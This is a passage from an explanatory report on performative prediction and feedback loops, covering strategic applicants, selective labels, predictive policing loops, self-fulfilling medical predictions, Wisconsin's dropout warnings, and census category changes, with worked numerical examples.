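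*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, identifies several other weaknesses of repeated retraining. Retraining can end at different stable models depending on where it starts, and successive models may rely more and more on the majority group, leaving minorities poorly represented.

### Accurate predictions and bad decisions

A model can make its own predictions come true by making people worse off. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss an employment office that withholds its best training courses from people at the highest risk of long-term unemployment, on the grounds that they wouldn't benefit. Many of them stay unemployed, partly because they missed those courses, so the predictions look right. In earlier work with Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin had found that high-risk workers were less likely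 to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most.

In their other case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors had trusted the low risk score and sent these patients home, the patients would have lost the care that kept their risk low. Unlike the employment office's mistake, this one would have shown up in the data, because the patients would have done worse than predicted.

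Zezulka and Genin would rather have an office predict each person's outcome both with and without the training course. This seems clearly better for deciding who should get a place, and officials who disagree about whom to favour could use the same predictions. It is also harder, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

A developer can also pursue goals besides accuracy. In performative prediction, the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, can be lower for good outcomes as well as for correct predictions. A school could choose a loss that falls whenever a pupil graduates. But *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that the loss must be fixed in advance, and that different choices can mean drastically different objectives.

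### Applicants who change their features

So far only the outcomes have reacted. In strategic classification, people change the features that a model reads. The standard version assumes that each person knows the model and picks new features x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f is the value of the model's decision and c is the cost of changing from the true features x. This is the kind of cost that Björkegren and colleagues estimated in Nairobi. Strategic classification is formally a special case of performative prediction, but the two start from different assumptions. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction relies on the data changing smoothly and doesn't model what each person wants.

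Say a lender wants to approve applicants whose true score is at least 60. Applicants can raise their recorded score for $20 a point without becoming any more likely to repay, and each would spend up to $200 to get the loan. If the cut-off is 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more will get in. A lender who foresees this will set the cut-off at 70, and then only people with a true score of 60 or more will find it worth paying to reach it.

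The lender's decisions are now perfectly accurate, but an applicant with a true score of 65 has to spend $100 to get a loan she already qualified for. Researchers call this cost to qualified people the social burden, and it can fall unevenly. If each point costs some applicants $40, those with true scores from 60 to 64 can't afford to reach 70, and the lender will reject them even though they qualify.

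Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the optimal rule under these standard assumptions produces the highest social burden within a broad class of alternative assumptions about behaviour. The standard assumptions also imply that someone with a score of 49 does nothing while someone with 50 raises their score all the way to the cut-off, but people don't usually behave like this. If even a fraction of the population does not act strategically, a stable model may no longer exist. Adding some randomness to people's responses makes the conclusions less extreme.

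Applicants may also imitate other people instead of calculating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which rejected applicants copy features from other people at random. If a fifth of applicants have a profile that the lender rejects 90 per cent of the time, and the rest have one that it rejects 10 per cent of the time, the first profile's share falls from 20 to about 7 per cent after one round. The lender's new files would contain far fewer applicants who look risky, but there would be no evidence that anyone had become safer to lend to.

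Approving more people can also do harm. A borrower who defaults loses money and gets a worse credit record, and ordinary training does not account for these effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research showing that, when these effects are counted, common fairness rules such as equal true positive rates may leave a disadvantaged group no better off in the long run than it would be without them.

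### Slow reactions

The basic theory assumes that the population has finished reacting before the office retrains its model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn what a lender rewards. The outcome of a loan also takes years to observe.

To model slow reactions, researchers use a distribution map that depends on the previous data as well as the model. Suppose the district's officials move only halfway towards their full response each year. Starting from θ = 0.1, annual retraining then gives 0.113, 0.120 and 0.125, compared with 0.125, 0.131 and 0.133 if officials reacted immediately. Retraining eventually reaches the same stable model in both cases.

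The delay matters more to a developer who is trying to find the optimum. After one year the gap has shown only half of its eventual response, so the developer would estimate ε at 0.125 instead of 0.25. Putting that into μ/(1 − 2ε) gives 0.133, when the true optimum is 0.2. The estimate would improve if the district left the model alone for several years, but officials would be using an outdated model in the meantime.

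### Power over the data

Morgenstern already understood that a monopoly forecast would affect events more than one of several competing forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence, called performative power. It is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by any action open to it:

P = max over actions f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(zᵤ, zᵤ(f))]

Here zᵤ is person u's current data, zᵤ(f) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and E is the expected value. If the school district can choose any θ from 0 to 0.5, it can change each pupil's chance of an assistant by at most 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 percentage points, from the starting point. Under suitable conditions, performative power also limits how much a firm can gain from steering, so a firm with no performative power can gain only from learning.

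A thought experiment estimates how much of a shopping site's search traffic Google could affect by changing the site's ranking. Suppose 80 per cent of the site's search referrals come from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two positions. An online experiment found that ranking a result lower could cut clicks on the first position by as much as 66 per cent. If that figure is reduced by a fifth to allow for the second position, Google could affect about 30 per cent of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

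In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the greatest performative power, and two firms offering identical services have none, because users can switch from one to the other. Most administrative offices are closer to the monopoly. A claimant in Rotterdam, for example, could not apply for benefits at another city hall with a more lenient model.

Having power over a decision is only one way to change people. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that the effect of a scientific representation depends on who encounters it and whether they believe it and act on it. A psychiatric category can therefore change people who have never had a file.

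People can also use their data to influence the model. Suppose a share α of users agree to add the same signal to their records, such as an unusual phrase in a text box, and to pair it with the outcome they want in the training data. Let ξ be the share of ordinary records that could contain the signal by chance. If the firm trains the best possible predictor on the combined data, the members' chance of getting the prediction they want is at least

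1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

If 1 per cent of users take part and the signal appears in one ordinary record in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90 per cent. If the signal appears in one ordinary record in a hundred, the guarantee drops to 1 per cent, so a small group needs a very rare signal. The members' reward also depends on how much the prediction affects their income or treatment.

Researchers have studied such tactics for gig workers and for musicians on streaming services. Benefit claimants would find them harder to use, since officials usually record the outcomes, although a weaker guarantee holds when members can't change their labels. Hacking describes a broader kind of resistance, such as the gay pride movement, which changed what a category meant. A hidden signal changes only what a model does with the category.

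### Where the theory stops

All of these results depend on the distribution map, and Kehrenberg and colleagues are not aware of any dataset that records a real one. Collecting such data would mean deploying many different models on real people and waiting for each reaction, which could be expensive or unethical. Researchers instead test their methods on invented data, or on real data with an invented reaction added. Under the theorem, retraining converges when ε is below γ/β, but an office will seldom know its ε.

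The sensitivity condition also assumes that people react to the model's exact parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues quote a remark that this is unlikely "unless the population being modelled consists mostly of data scientists". Some versions of the theory assume, more realistically, that people react only to the model's predictions.

An office can learn part of the map from its own history. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) proposes treating each past prediction as an extra feature when training a model of the outcome. The office must have kept its predictions, and they must vary in some way that the other features don't explain. In the school example, the office can separate the effect of the code from the effect of the prediction if it has files from two years with different models. One year's files aren't enough, because every pupil with the code got the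 same prediction. If the gap was 0.20 when θ was 0 and 0.25 when θ was 0.1, then ε is 0.05/(2 × 0.1) = 0.25, as long as nothing else changed between the two years, such as the budget or the head of special education.

The definition of performative prediction is also broad. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* notes that the data may respond to a model "essentially arbitrarily". The same mathematics can therefore cover traffic, loans and schools, but almost any change after deployment fits some distribution map. The theory makes useful predictions only once somebody restricts the map, for example by assuming a small ε, and that assumption needs evidence.

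Philosophers have a similar complaint about the word "performativity". Ortmann, in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, finds scholars using it for anything from scientists' speech acts to self-fulfilling prophecies. Ortmann proposes calling a claim generically performative if it has any effect on the world, and reflexively performative if it affects the thing it describes in a way that bears on whether the claim is true. Performative prediction is about the second kind. Within that kind, Zezulka and Genin separate the effect of a prediction about one person on that person's outcome, which is easier to anticipate, from diffuse effects on a whole population, where they put Hacking's example of multiple personality.

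A single ε also combines the different ways a category can affect the data. It could be 0.25 because officials gave more help to pupils with the code, or because staff became more careful about recording the assistants these pupils already had.

Hacking's looping effect raises a more basic difficulty, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that their framework does not adequately capture it. The distribution map can change how many people have each combination of features and outcomes, but the list of possible features and outcomes stays fixed. In a looping effect, experts may revise the list or change what an entry on it means. Allowing for slow reactions doesn't solve this, because the data still have to use the same list throughout. A mathematician could add every category that experts might one day adopt, but would need to know them in advance, and nobody in 1943 could have listed the later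 autism spectrum.

Suppose the district has reached its stable model, with 1,000 pupils in each group. About 633 pupils with the autism code have an assistant, as do about 367 pupils without the code. The authorities then widen the criteria, and 250 typical pupils from the group without the code receive it. If every child keeps the same support as before, about 725 of the 1,250 pupils with the code have an assistant, or 58 per cent. The gap between the groups has fallen from 27 to 21 percentage points. A developer who knew only the distribution map would conclude that people had reacted to the model, and would retrain it on a code whose meaning had changed.

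## Models that help create the records they learn from

Many offices see only some people's outcomes. A model directs staff towards certain people, staff make records about those people, and the records train the next model. The theory of performative prediction usually assumes instead that the office sees everyone's outcome once people have reacted to a model.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court can find out whether a defendant released on bail was arrested again, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Outcomes recorded only for people selected by an earlier decision are called selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for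 a disease. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, hiring, policing, lending and financial audits. Rotterdam's fraud labels have the same problem.

Selective labels can preserve a mistake indefinitely. In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients of type A and 1,000 of type B, 8 per cent of each type have a disease. The clinic tests everyone whose estimated risk is at least 5 per cent. By chance, its first model puts the risk at 8 per cent for type A and 3 per cent for type B, so the clinic tests only type A, finding 80 cases and missing the 80 in type B. If the developers leave untested patients out of the next training set, they get no new evidence about type B. If they count untested patients as healthy, the estimate for type B falls further. Retraining would have corrected an equally large overestimate, 13 per cent, because the clinic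 would have tested those patients.

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in an AI system where one component decides which proposed actions to carry out. If option i comes up with frequency p(i), and the system tries it with probability e(i), its share of the training data is proportional to

p(i) × e(i)

An option with e(i) = 0 never appears in the data, no matter how often it comes up. The paper's remedy is to keep e(i) above some minimum for every option. For the clinic, this would mean testing a few randomly chosen type B patients.

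*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers both how a model filters its later training data and how people react to the model. A developer who retrains only on accepted applicants sees a population that has reacted to the previous model and been filtered by it.

Evaluating an algorithm from these records is even harder when the person deciding knows things that are not in the file. A judge may release one of two defendants with identical records because his employer has come to court to vouch for him. Released defendants may then be safer than jailed ones who look the same on paper. For such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can derive only a range for how accurate and fair an algorithm could be. Exact figures require assuming that the records account for the judge's choices and that every kind of defendant had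 some chance of release.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss these problems because they use only known outcomes. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma, nobody will learn whether the patient could have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examined predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. Models that performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes gave very different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown.

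### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by what a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system next time | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The people themselves | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
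| Feature | The recorded facts about people | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
| Model | Which records are available for retraining | An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them |

Selective labels produce the last kind. Several loops can operate at once, and each may need a different remedy. An employer can correct a model loop by collecting records on different people, but better records will not undo a change in someone's opinions.

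A loop can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends a video to 1,000 users from two equally interested groups. Initially, the platform's records understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As new clicks updated the records, this gap shrank to about zero. The simulation assumed that the new clicks measured interest accurately, so the loop replaced bad measurements with good ones. In another simulation, the second group started out less interested in the video, and users who did not get the recommendation left. New users tended to resemble those who remained, and the second group shrank from 504 users to 89.

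### Drug arrests in Oakland

Police often discover drug crimes only where they patrol, so their records depend partly on where they have been. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a simulated population matching the city's. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

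Lum and Isaac then ran Oakland's drug-crime records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. Like a model of earthquake aftershocks, the algorithm raises the predicted crime rate at a location for a while after each recorded crime. It uses the type, place and time of crimes, but no information about race. Even so, extra policing at its daily hotspots for 2011 would have affected Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

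To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted and other areas grew. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group points out in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this result does not require the estimates of drug use to be right. It does depend on the assumed 20 per cent, so the simulation shows how the algorithm would respond to extra discoveries, but not how many extra crimes real patrols would find. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions that police had actually used, and that independent reviews are rare because the companies have not released their raw data.

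### Why one district gets every patrol

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as draws from an urn. The urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each morning, an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district it represents. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour, which makes her more likely to patrol that district again.

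If the two districts have equal crime rates, the mix of balls eventually settles at a proportion that depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. The officer could spend 90 per cent of her time in one of two identical districts and find nothing in her records to suggest a mistake.

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 11 per cent of the time in A and 10 per cent of the time in B. In the long run, A gets every patrol. If x is A's share of patrols, new records arrive in the ratio

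0.11x : 0.10(1 − x)

The ratio of A's new records to B's is always 1.1 times the ratio of their patrols. If patrols are split evenly for 1,000 days, they produce about 55 records from A and 50 from B. These records raise A's share of patrols above half, so the next batch of records favours A slightly more. No split can last, because A's higher crime rate affects the records twice, directly and through the extra patrols it has already attracted. Patrols in proportion to crime would give A only 11/21 of the total, or 52.4 per cent.

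Patrols can take an extremely long time to concentrate in one district. Ignoring chance and starting from equal records, A would reach 90 per cent of patrols only after its records had multiplied about 31 billion times. The process is much faster when the system discards old records, which otherwise slow the change. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts over 1,000 days, giving each ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after each round. The urn moved towards sending every patrol to the district with more drug crime, although that district had only 56.7 per cent of the crime.

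Crimes that residents report limit the loop, because they enter the data regardless of where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and residents report crimes at the true rates, A's share in the 11 and 10 per cent example settles at 53.6 per cent, slightly above its true share of 52.4 per cent. The all-or-nothing result therefore applies to crimes that police mostly find for themselves.

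The correction is to discard records from a district in proportion to how often police go there. If district A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and district B gets 100, officers will find about 99 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dropping 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's leaves 9.9 and 9, which matches the true ratio of 11 to 10. An office can apply this filter without changing the forecasting software. When Ensign and colleagues tried it with PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts varied around the correct split but remained noisy.

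The example discards about 83 per cent of the records. Giving records less weight where there are more patrols would serve the same purpose without discarding any, but either method needs some patrols in both districts. Both also assume that a patrol is equally likely to notice a given crime in either district. If officers search people more readily in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate A's crime rate.

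### A field trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from real patrols in Los Angeles, during a trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and officers did not know which. Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote the paper that described PredPol's method.

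The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ detectably between algorithm days and comparison days, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. Inside the boxes, there were roughly twice as many arrests on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, at 8.5 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent.

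Because the days were chosen at random, this is good evidence that replacing the analyst's map with the algorithm's did not greatly change who was arrested. It cannot show that the arrests were fair, since the analyst's map may have sent officers to the same communities. Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

The trial also did not test for a runaway loop. The two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, so each division's crime files presumably mixed the results of both. The algorithm also worked from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, while the Oakland simulation used drug crimes. The two findings are therefore compatible. Brantingham and colleagues think pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

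If patrols deter burglars, a loop based on burglary reports could instead send police away from the boxes they have visited, because those boxes would produce fewer reports. At the average amount of patrolling, crime fell by an average of 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 per cent with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

### Patients who die as predicted

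A hospital may reserve a burdensome or scarce treatment for the patients it expects to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses a hypothetical case of radiotherapy for advanced cancer to show how a model can lead to bad choices about whom to treat and still look accurate.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, so the hospital starts giving radiotherapy only to them. But radiotherapy does nothing for the survival of that group, while only 20 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months without it. Among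 the next 200 patients with the same mix of tumours, the new policy would therefore lead to 20 more deaths within six months and improve nobody's survival.

Here the AUC, the ranking score used for Delphi-2M, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. For a model that sorts patients into two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors it put in the better group and the share of those who died whom it put in the worse group.

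Before: (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60

After: (60/80 + 80/120) / 2 = 0.71

The AUC rises because withholding treatment has widened the difference between the groups. If the hospital had instead treated nobody at first and then used the model to treat the fast group, 20 more people would have survived and the AUC would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.60. A manager who judged the model by its AUC would therefore prefer the harmful policy to the helpful one.

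A calibration check would reveal the harm at first, because the model predicted 40 survivors in the fast group and only 20 survived. After retraining, the model would correctly predict 20. It would then be performatively stable, and nothing in the new files would show that radiotherapy could have saved another 20. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment either has not changed treatment or has changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

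The proofs use a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model relies on a single yes-or-no feature. In simulations with a range of plausible treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The results show that accuracy is the wrong test of such a policy, but they don't measure how often hospitals make this mistake. Doctors do treat some patients with small-cell lung cancer less aggressively because a prognostic score predicts a poor outcome.

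### Retraining on altered outcomes

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a hospital that keeps retraining a model on outcomes that the model's predictions have changed. They used 31,269 intensive-care records, in which about 10 per cent of patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and a doctor trusted it, the simulation changed the recorded outcome from survival to death, as if the patient had received only palliative care.

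Among 1,000 such patients, 100 would normally die. If the model wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 900 and doctors always follow it, another 180 die. The next training set then contains 280 deaths, and the retrained model predicts death more readily. In the simulation, the developers reset the alarm threshold after every update to keep the false-alarm rate in the files at 20 per cent. But many earlier false alarms now appeared in the files as correct, so the false-alarm rate on untouched test records kept rising. The AUC hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order.

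It is extreme to assume that doctors trust the model completely and that every false alarm is followed by a death, and Adam and colleagues found that sceptical doctors greatly weakened the loop. Keeping all the old records in the training data also slowed the rise in false alarms, while retraining only on the latest year was among the worst options. Earlier research on the same hospital had recommended using only the latest year because models retrained that way adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. A developer who can't tell the effects of a new record system from those of a feedback loop could easily choose the wrong remedy.

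### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A warning that leads to effective help should make its own prediction less accurate. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 features, including test scores, race, family income and facts about the school, to sort pupils into low, moderate and high risk. If a high-risk label leads to tutoring that keeps a pupil in school, the pupil's record will show that they graduated. A model trained on that record may then rate similar pupils as low risk, and they may miss out on tutoring.

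This loop would be slow because the models could learn only from cohorts whose outcomes were known. The department trained new models every year on the five most recent such cohorts, so the 2020–21 model for eighth-graders used records of pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system with records on about 215,000 pupils and found an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent at moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent at high risk. Overall, the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80 per cent, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and others about 0.6, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils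 first would have put the white pupils ahead of the others.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and below the cut-offs, as in the Massachusetts study of test labels. The department labelled pupils high-risk if their score plus a margin of about 0.03 was still below a threshold of 0.785. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2 to 11.6. Being labelled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have done substantial good or none. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response, so it is also hard to say what the labels led to.

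Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11 per cent of pupils whom the first model scored lowest, 61 per cent graduated on time; for the second model, the figure was 68 per cent. If tutoring adds five percentage points to the chances of anyone who is not already very likely to graduate, tutoring 1,000 pupils from either group will produce about 50 extra graduates.

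That argument is persuasive for help that works about equally well for everyone in difficulty, but the study could not establish that such help exists. The school-level model also overlooks pupils who struggle in good schools. About 10 per cent of pupils in the test data were outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating. Still, five high schools out of more than 500 accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and a department can find those schools without a file on every child. Funding them would also avoid labelling individual pupils as at risk, a label that teachers and parents might respond to.

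### Measuring a loop

An office can measure some of these effects by randomly choosing where to use a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some care-givers and not others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. To capture the effects of retraining as well, an office would have to randomise whole hospitals or police districts and retrain each group's model on its own records, which would take many sites and a long time. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, in which roughly half the schools adopted a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but there was no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. A year was too short to see whether more pupils graduated, or what a model trained on their outcomes would predict.

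Randomising individual decisions can fill in missing labels more quickly. If the clinic tested a random 5 per cent of its type B patients, it would do 50 tests and find about four cases. Each case would represent 20 patients, giving the correct total of 80, but chance could easily make the estimate 40 or 120. Adam and colleagues doubt that hospitals would accept random recommendations, because doctors may lose trust in a model that treats similar patients differently. In a bail court, randomising could lead to a crime by someone released at random or the unjust detention of someone who was safe to release.

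A comparison at a cut-off, as in Wisconsin, is much cheaper because the office already has the records, but it is imprecise. The main Wisconsin comparison used 1,888 pupils and produced an interval almost 14 points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many pupils. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, and it would be unreliable if staff could move people across the line, as they apparently did in Colombia. The comparison measures how a label affects people, but provides little information about how the next model will respond to their records.

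An office can also leave a random group unscored and use its records to check or train later models. A hospital that left 5 per cent of 10,000 patients unscored would have 500 such records. If 10 per cent of those patients died, the estimated death rate would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, too wide to detect a small effect. If the model helps patients, the unscored group also misses that benefit. Random selection is essential because the organisations that ignore a model are seldom typical. In Wisconsin, the districts that used the scores had more pupils and lower graduation rates than those that did not. Doctors still decide which unscored patients to test, so even a random group has selective labels.

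## What happens when categories are revised or abolished

Retraining and randomised trials both compare records from different years or places, which works only if each code means the same thing in all of them. Officials occasionally change the list of codes, sometimes because people classified under it have objected. Developers then have old records under one scheme, new records under another, and a model that fits only the old one.

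### People who did not fit the form

In 2000, after multiracial families had marched on Washington, the census began to let people report more than one race, as Tang (2026) notes in *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data*. The rule came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets standards for federal statistics. OMB's 1997 decision also separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, which made five minimum categories for race, and kept Hispanic origin as a separate ethnicity. The census form had a sixth box, "some other race". People can combine the six boxes in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 ways. A developer who gives each combination its own column will find most of the columns nearly empty.

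The 1997 standards still had no separate category for people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa (MENA) and classified them as White. Arab American organisations campaigned for decades to change this. In the 2020 census, about 3.5 million people wrote in a MENA origin, according to comments by the Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force (2026), a group of researchers and advocates. About 80 per cent of them wrote it under "White" and 16 per cent under "some other race". The Census Bureau still included most of them in the White total in its published tables.

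The Bureau had already tested a separate MENA box in 2015, in a trial with about 1.2 million housing units. Adding the box cut the share of people of MENA origin who reported only "White" from 85.5 per cent to 20 per cent, and 79 per cent ticked the new category. The Task Force was lobbying for the change, but the figures come from the Bureau's own research. An effect that large leaves little doubt that the old count of White people depended heavily on which other boxes the form offered.

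Latino respondents had a similar problem. "Some other race", meant as a small leftover category, reached 15.1 per cent of respondents in 2020, and more than 90 per cent of the people in it had identified as Hispanic in the separate ethnicity question. A combined question with detailed boxes cut the category's share to about 1 per cent in the 2015 test.

OMB (2024) adopted a single question on race and ethnicity that allows several answers, and added a MENA category separate from White. Many civil-rights groups supported this revision, though many had fought the multiracial option. Some researchers worried that a combined question would blur the distinction between race and ethnicity and produce poorer statistics on Afro-Latinos (Michigan Public, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, 2026).

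Statistics Netherlands had long divided residents with a foreign background into "western" and "non-western", counting Japan and Indonesia as western but Turkey as non-western. In 2022 it replaced these categories with continents and a few common countries of origin. Dutch registers hold each person's country of birth, so the office can sort old records into the new groups, but a developer who had kept only the label "non-western" would have to guess.

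### The same name for a different group

Between 2010 and 2020, the number of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 9 million to 33.8 million, or from 2.9 to 10.2 per cent of the population. The Census Bureau attributed part of the increase to demographic change and a substantial share to improvements in question design, coding and processing (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*).

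Coritz and Marks explain in *Census Bureau Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates* that coding means giving each answer a number from a code list. If someone ticks "White" and writes "Argentinian" in the space below, one coding rule would count that person only as White, while another would treat the written answer as a second race and count the person under both "White" and "some other race". Switching from the first rule to the second would increase the number of people counted as multiracial, even if everyone gave the same answers as before.

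Suppose a health model learned in 2010 that 10 per cent of multiracial people have some illness. If the 24.8 million people added by 2020 have a rate of 20 per cent, the rate for the whole group is now

(9 × 10% + 24.8 × 20%) / 33.8 ≈ 17%

The model would underestimate the group's risk by 7 points although nobody's health had changed.

A revision that changes the codes themselves is at least easy to notice. On 1 October 2015, American hospitals and insurers switched from the ninth revision of the ICD, which had roughly 14,000 diagnosis codes, to the tenth, which had nearly 70,000. For a model with one column per old code, every patient in the next morning's files would have had a row of zeros, the same as a patient with no diagnoses. The predicted risks would have dropped across the whole hospital, and staff would have noticed within hours. By contrast, the multiracial category kept its name,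 so a model trained on the 2010 data would have run on the 2020 data without an error message.

### Translating old records

To keep using old files, developers need a crosswalk, a table or model that translates records from the old scheme into the new one. Some old codes have one successor, but others split into several. The ninth revision had a code for pain in a joint of the lower leg, while the tenth has separate codes for the right knee and the left. The old record doesn't include the side, so the crosswalk can only assign a probability to each new code.

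This invented crosswalk covers a town with 8,000 people under the old code "White" and 2,000 under "some other race". Each row shows how people with one old code would answer the new question, assuming, for simplicity, that everyone gives a single answer.

| Old code | New: White | New: MENA | New: Hispanic or Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Some other race | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

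Write Nⱼ for the number of people with old code j, and P(k | j) for the probability that such a person gets new code k. The estimated number with new code k is

Σ Nⱼ × P(k | j)

The MENA total is 8,000 × 0.04 + 2,000 × 0.03 = 380. The same method gives 7,240 White and 2,380 Hispanic residents for the town.

The totals are fine if the probabilities are right, but a model needs a code for each person. Giving everyone the likeliest new code labels all 8,000 White again and leaves the town with no recorded MENA residents. Assigning codes at random in the right proportions instead labels about 320 people with the old White code as MENA, but only about 4 per cent of them, or 13 people, would have chosen that answer themselves. If MENA residents have a 20 per cent risk of some illness and everyone else with the old White code has a 10 per cent risk, the people randomly labelled MENA and those labelled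 White will both have an average risk of 0.04 × 20 + 0.96 × 10 = 10.4 per cent. A model trained on these files would find no difference in risk between the two categories.

More information about each person helps. A birthplace in Lebanon makes the MENA answer much more likely than 4 per cent, though the translated category then adds little to the birthplace data the model already has. Location also affects the accuracy of totals. In a neighbourhood where 30 per cent of the people coded White would choose MENA, applying the town-wide probabilities would give an estimate of 40 such people in every 1,000 coded White, when the correct figure is 300.

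The probabilities are also hard to get. A test that gives the two forms to different households shows how often each answer occurs on each form, but not who would switch. At the 2015 percentages, 855 of 1,000 people of MENA origin would report only "White" on the old form and 200 would on the new one. If all 200 were among the 855, 655 of the 855 would switch, or 77 per cent. But as many as 145 of the 200 could have answered differently on the old form, in which case 800 of the 855 would switch, or 94 per cent. Narrowing that range requires asking the same people both questions. The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on the Current Population Survey and SPD15* (2025) describes an experiment, due to begin in November 2025, to compare reporting under the 1997 and 2024 standards. This experiment would be the natural source for a crosswalk.

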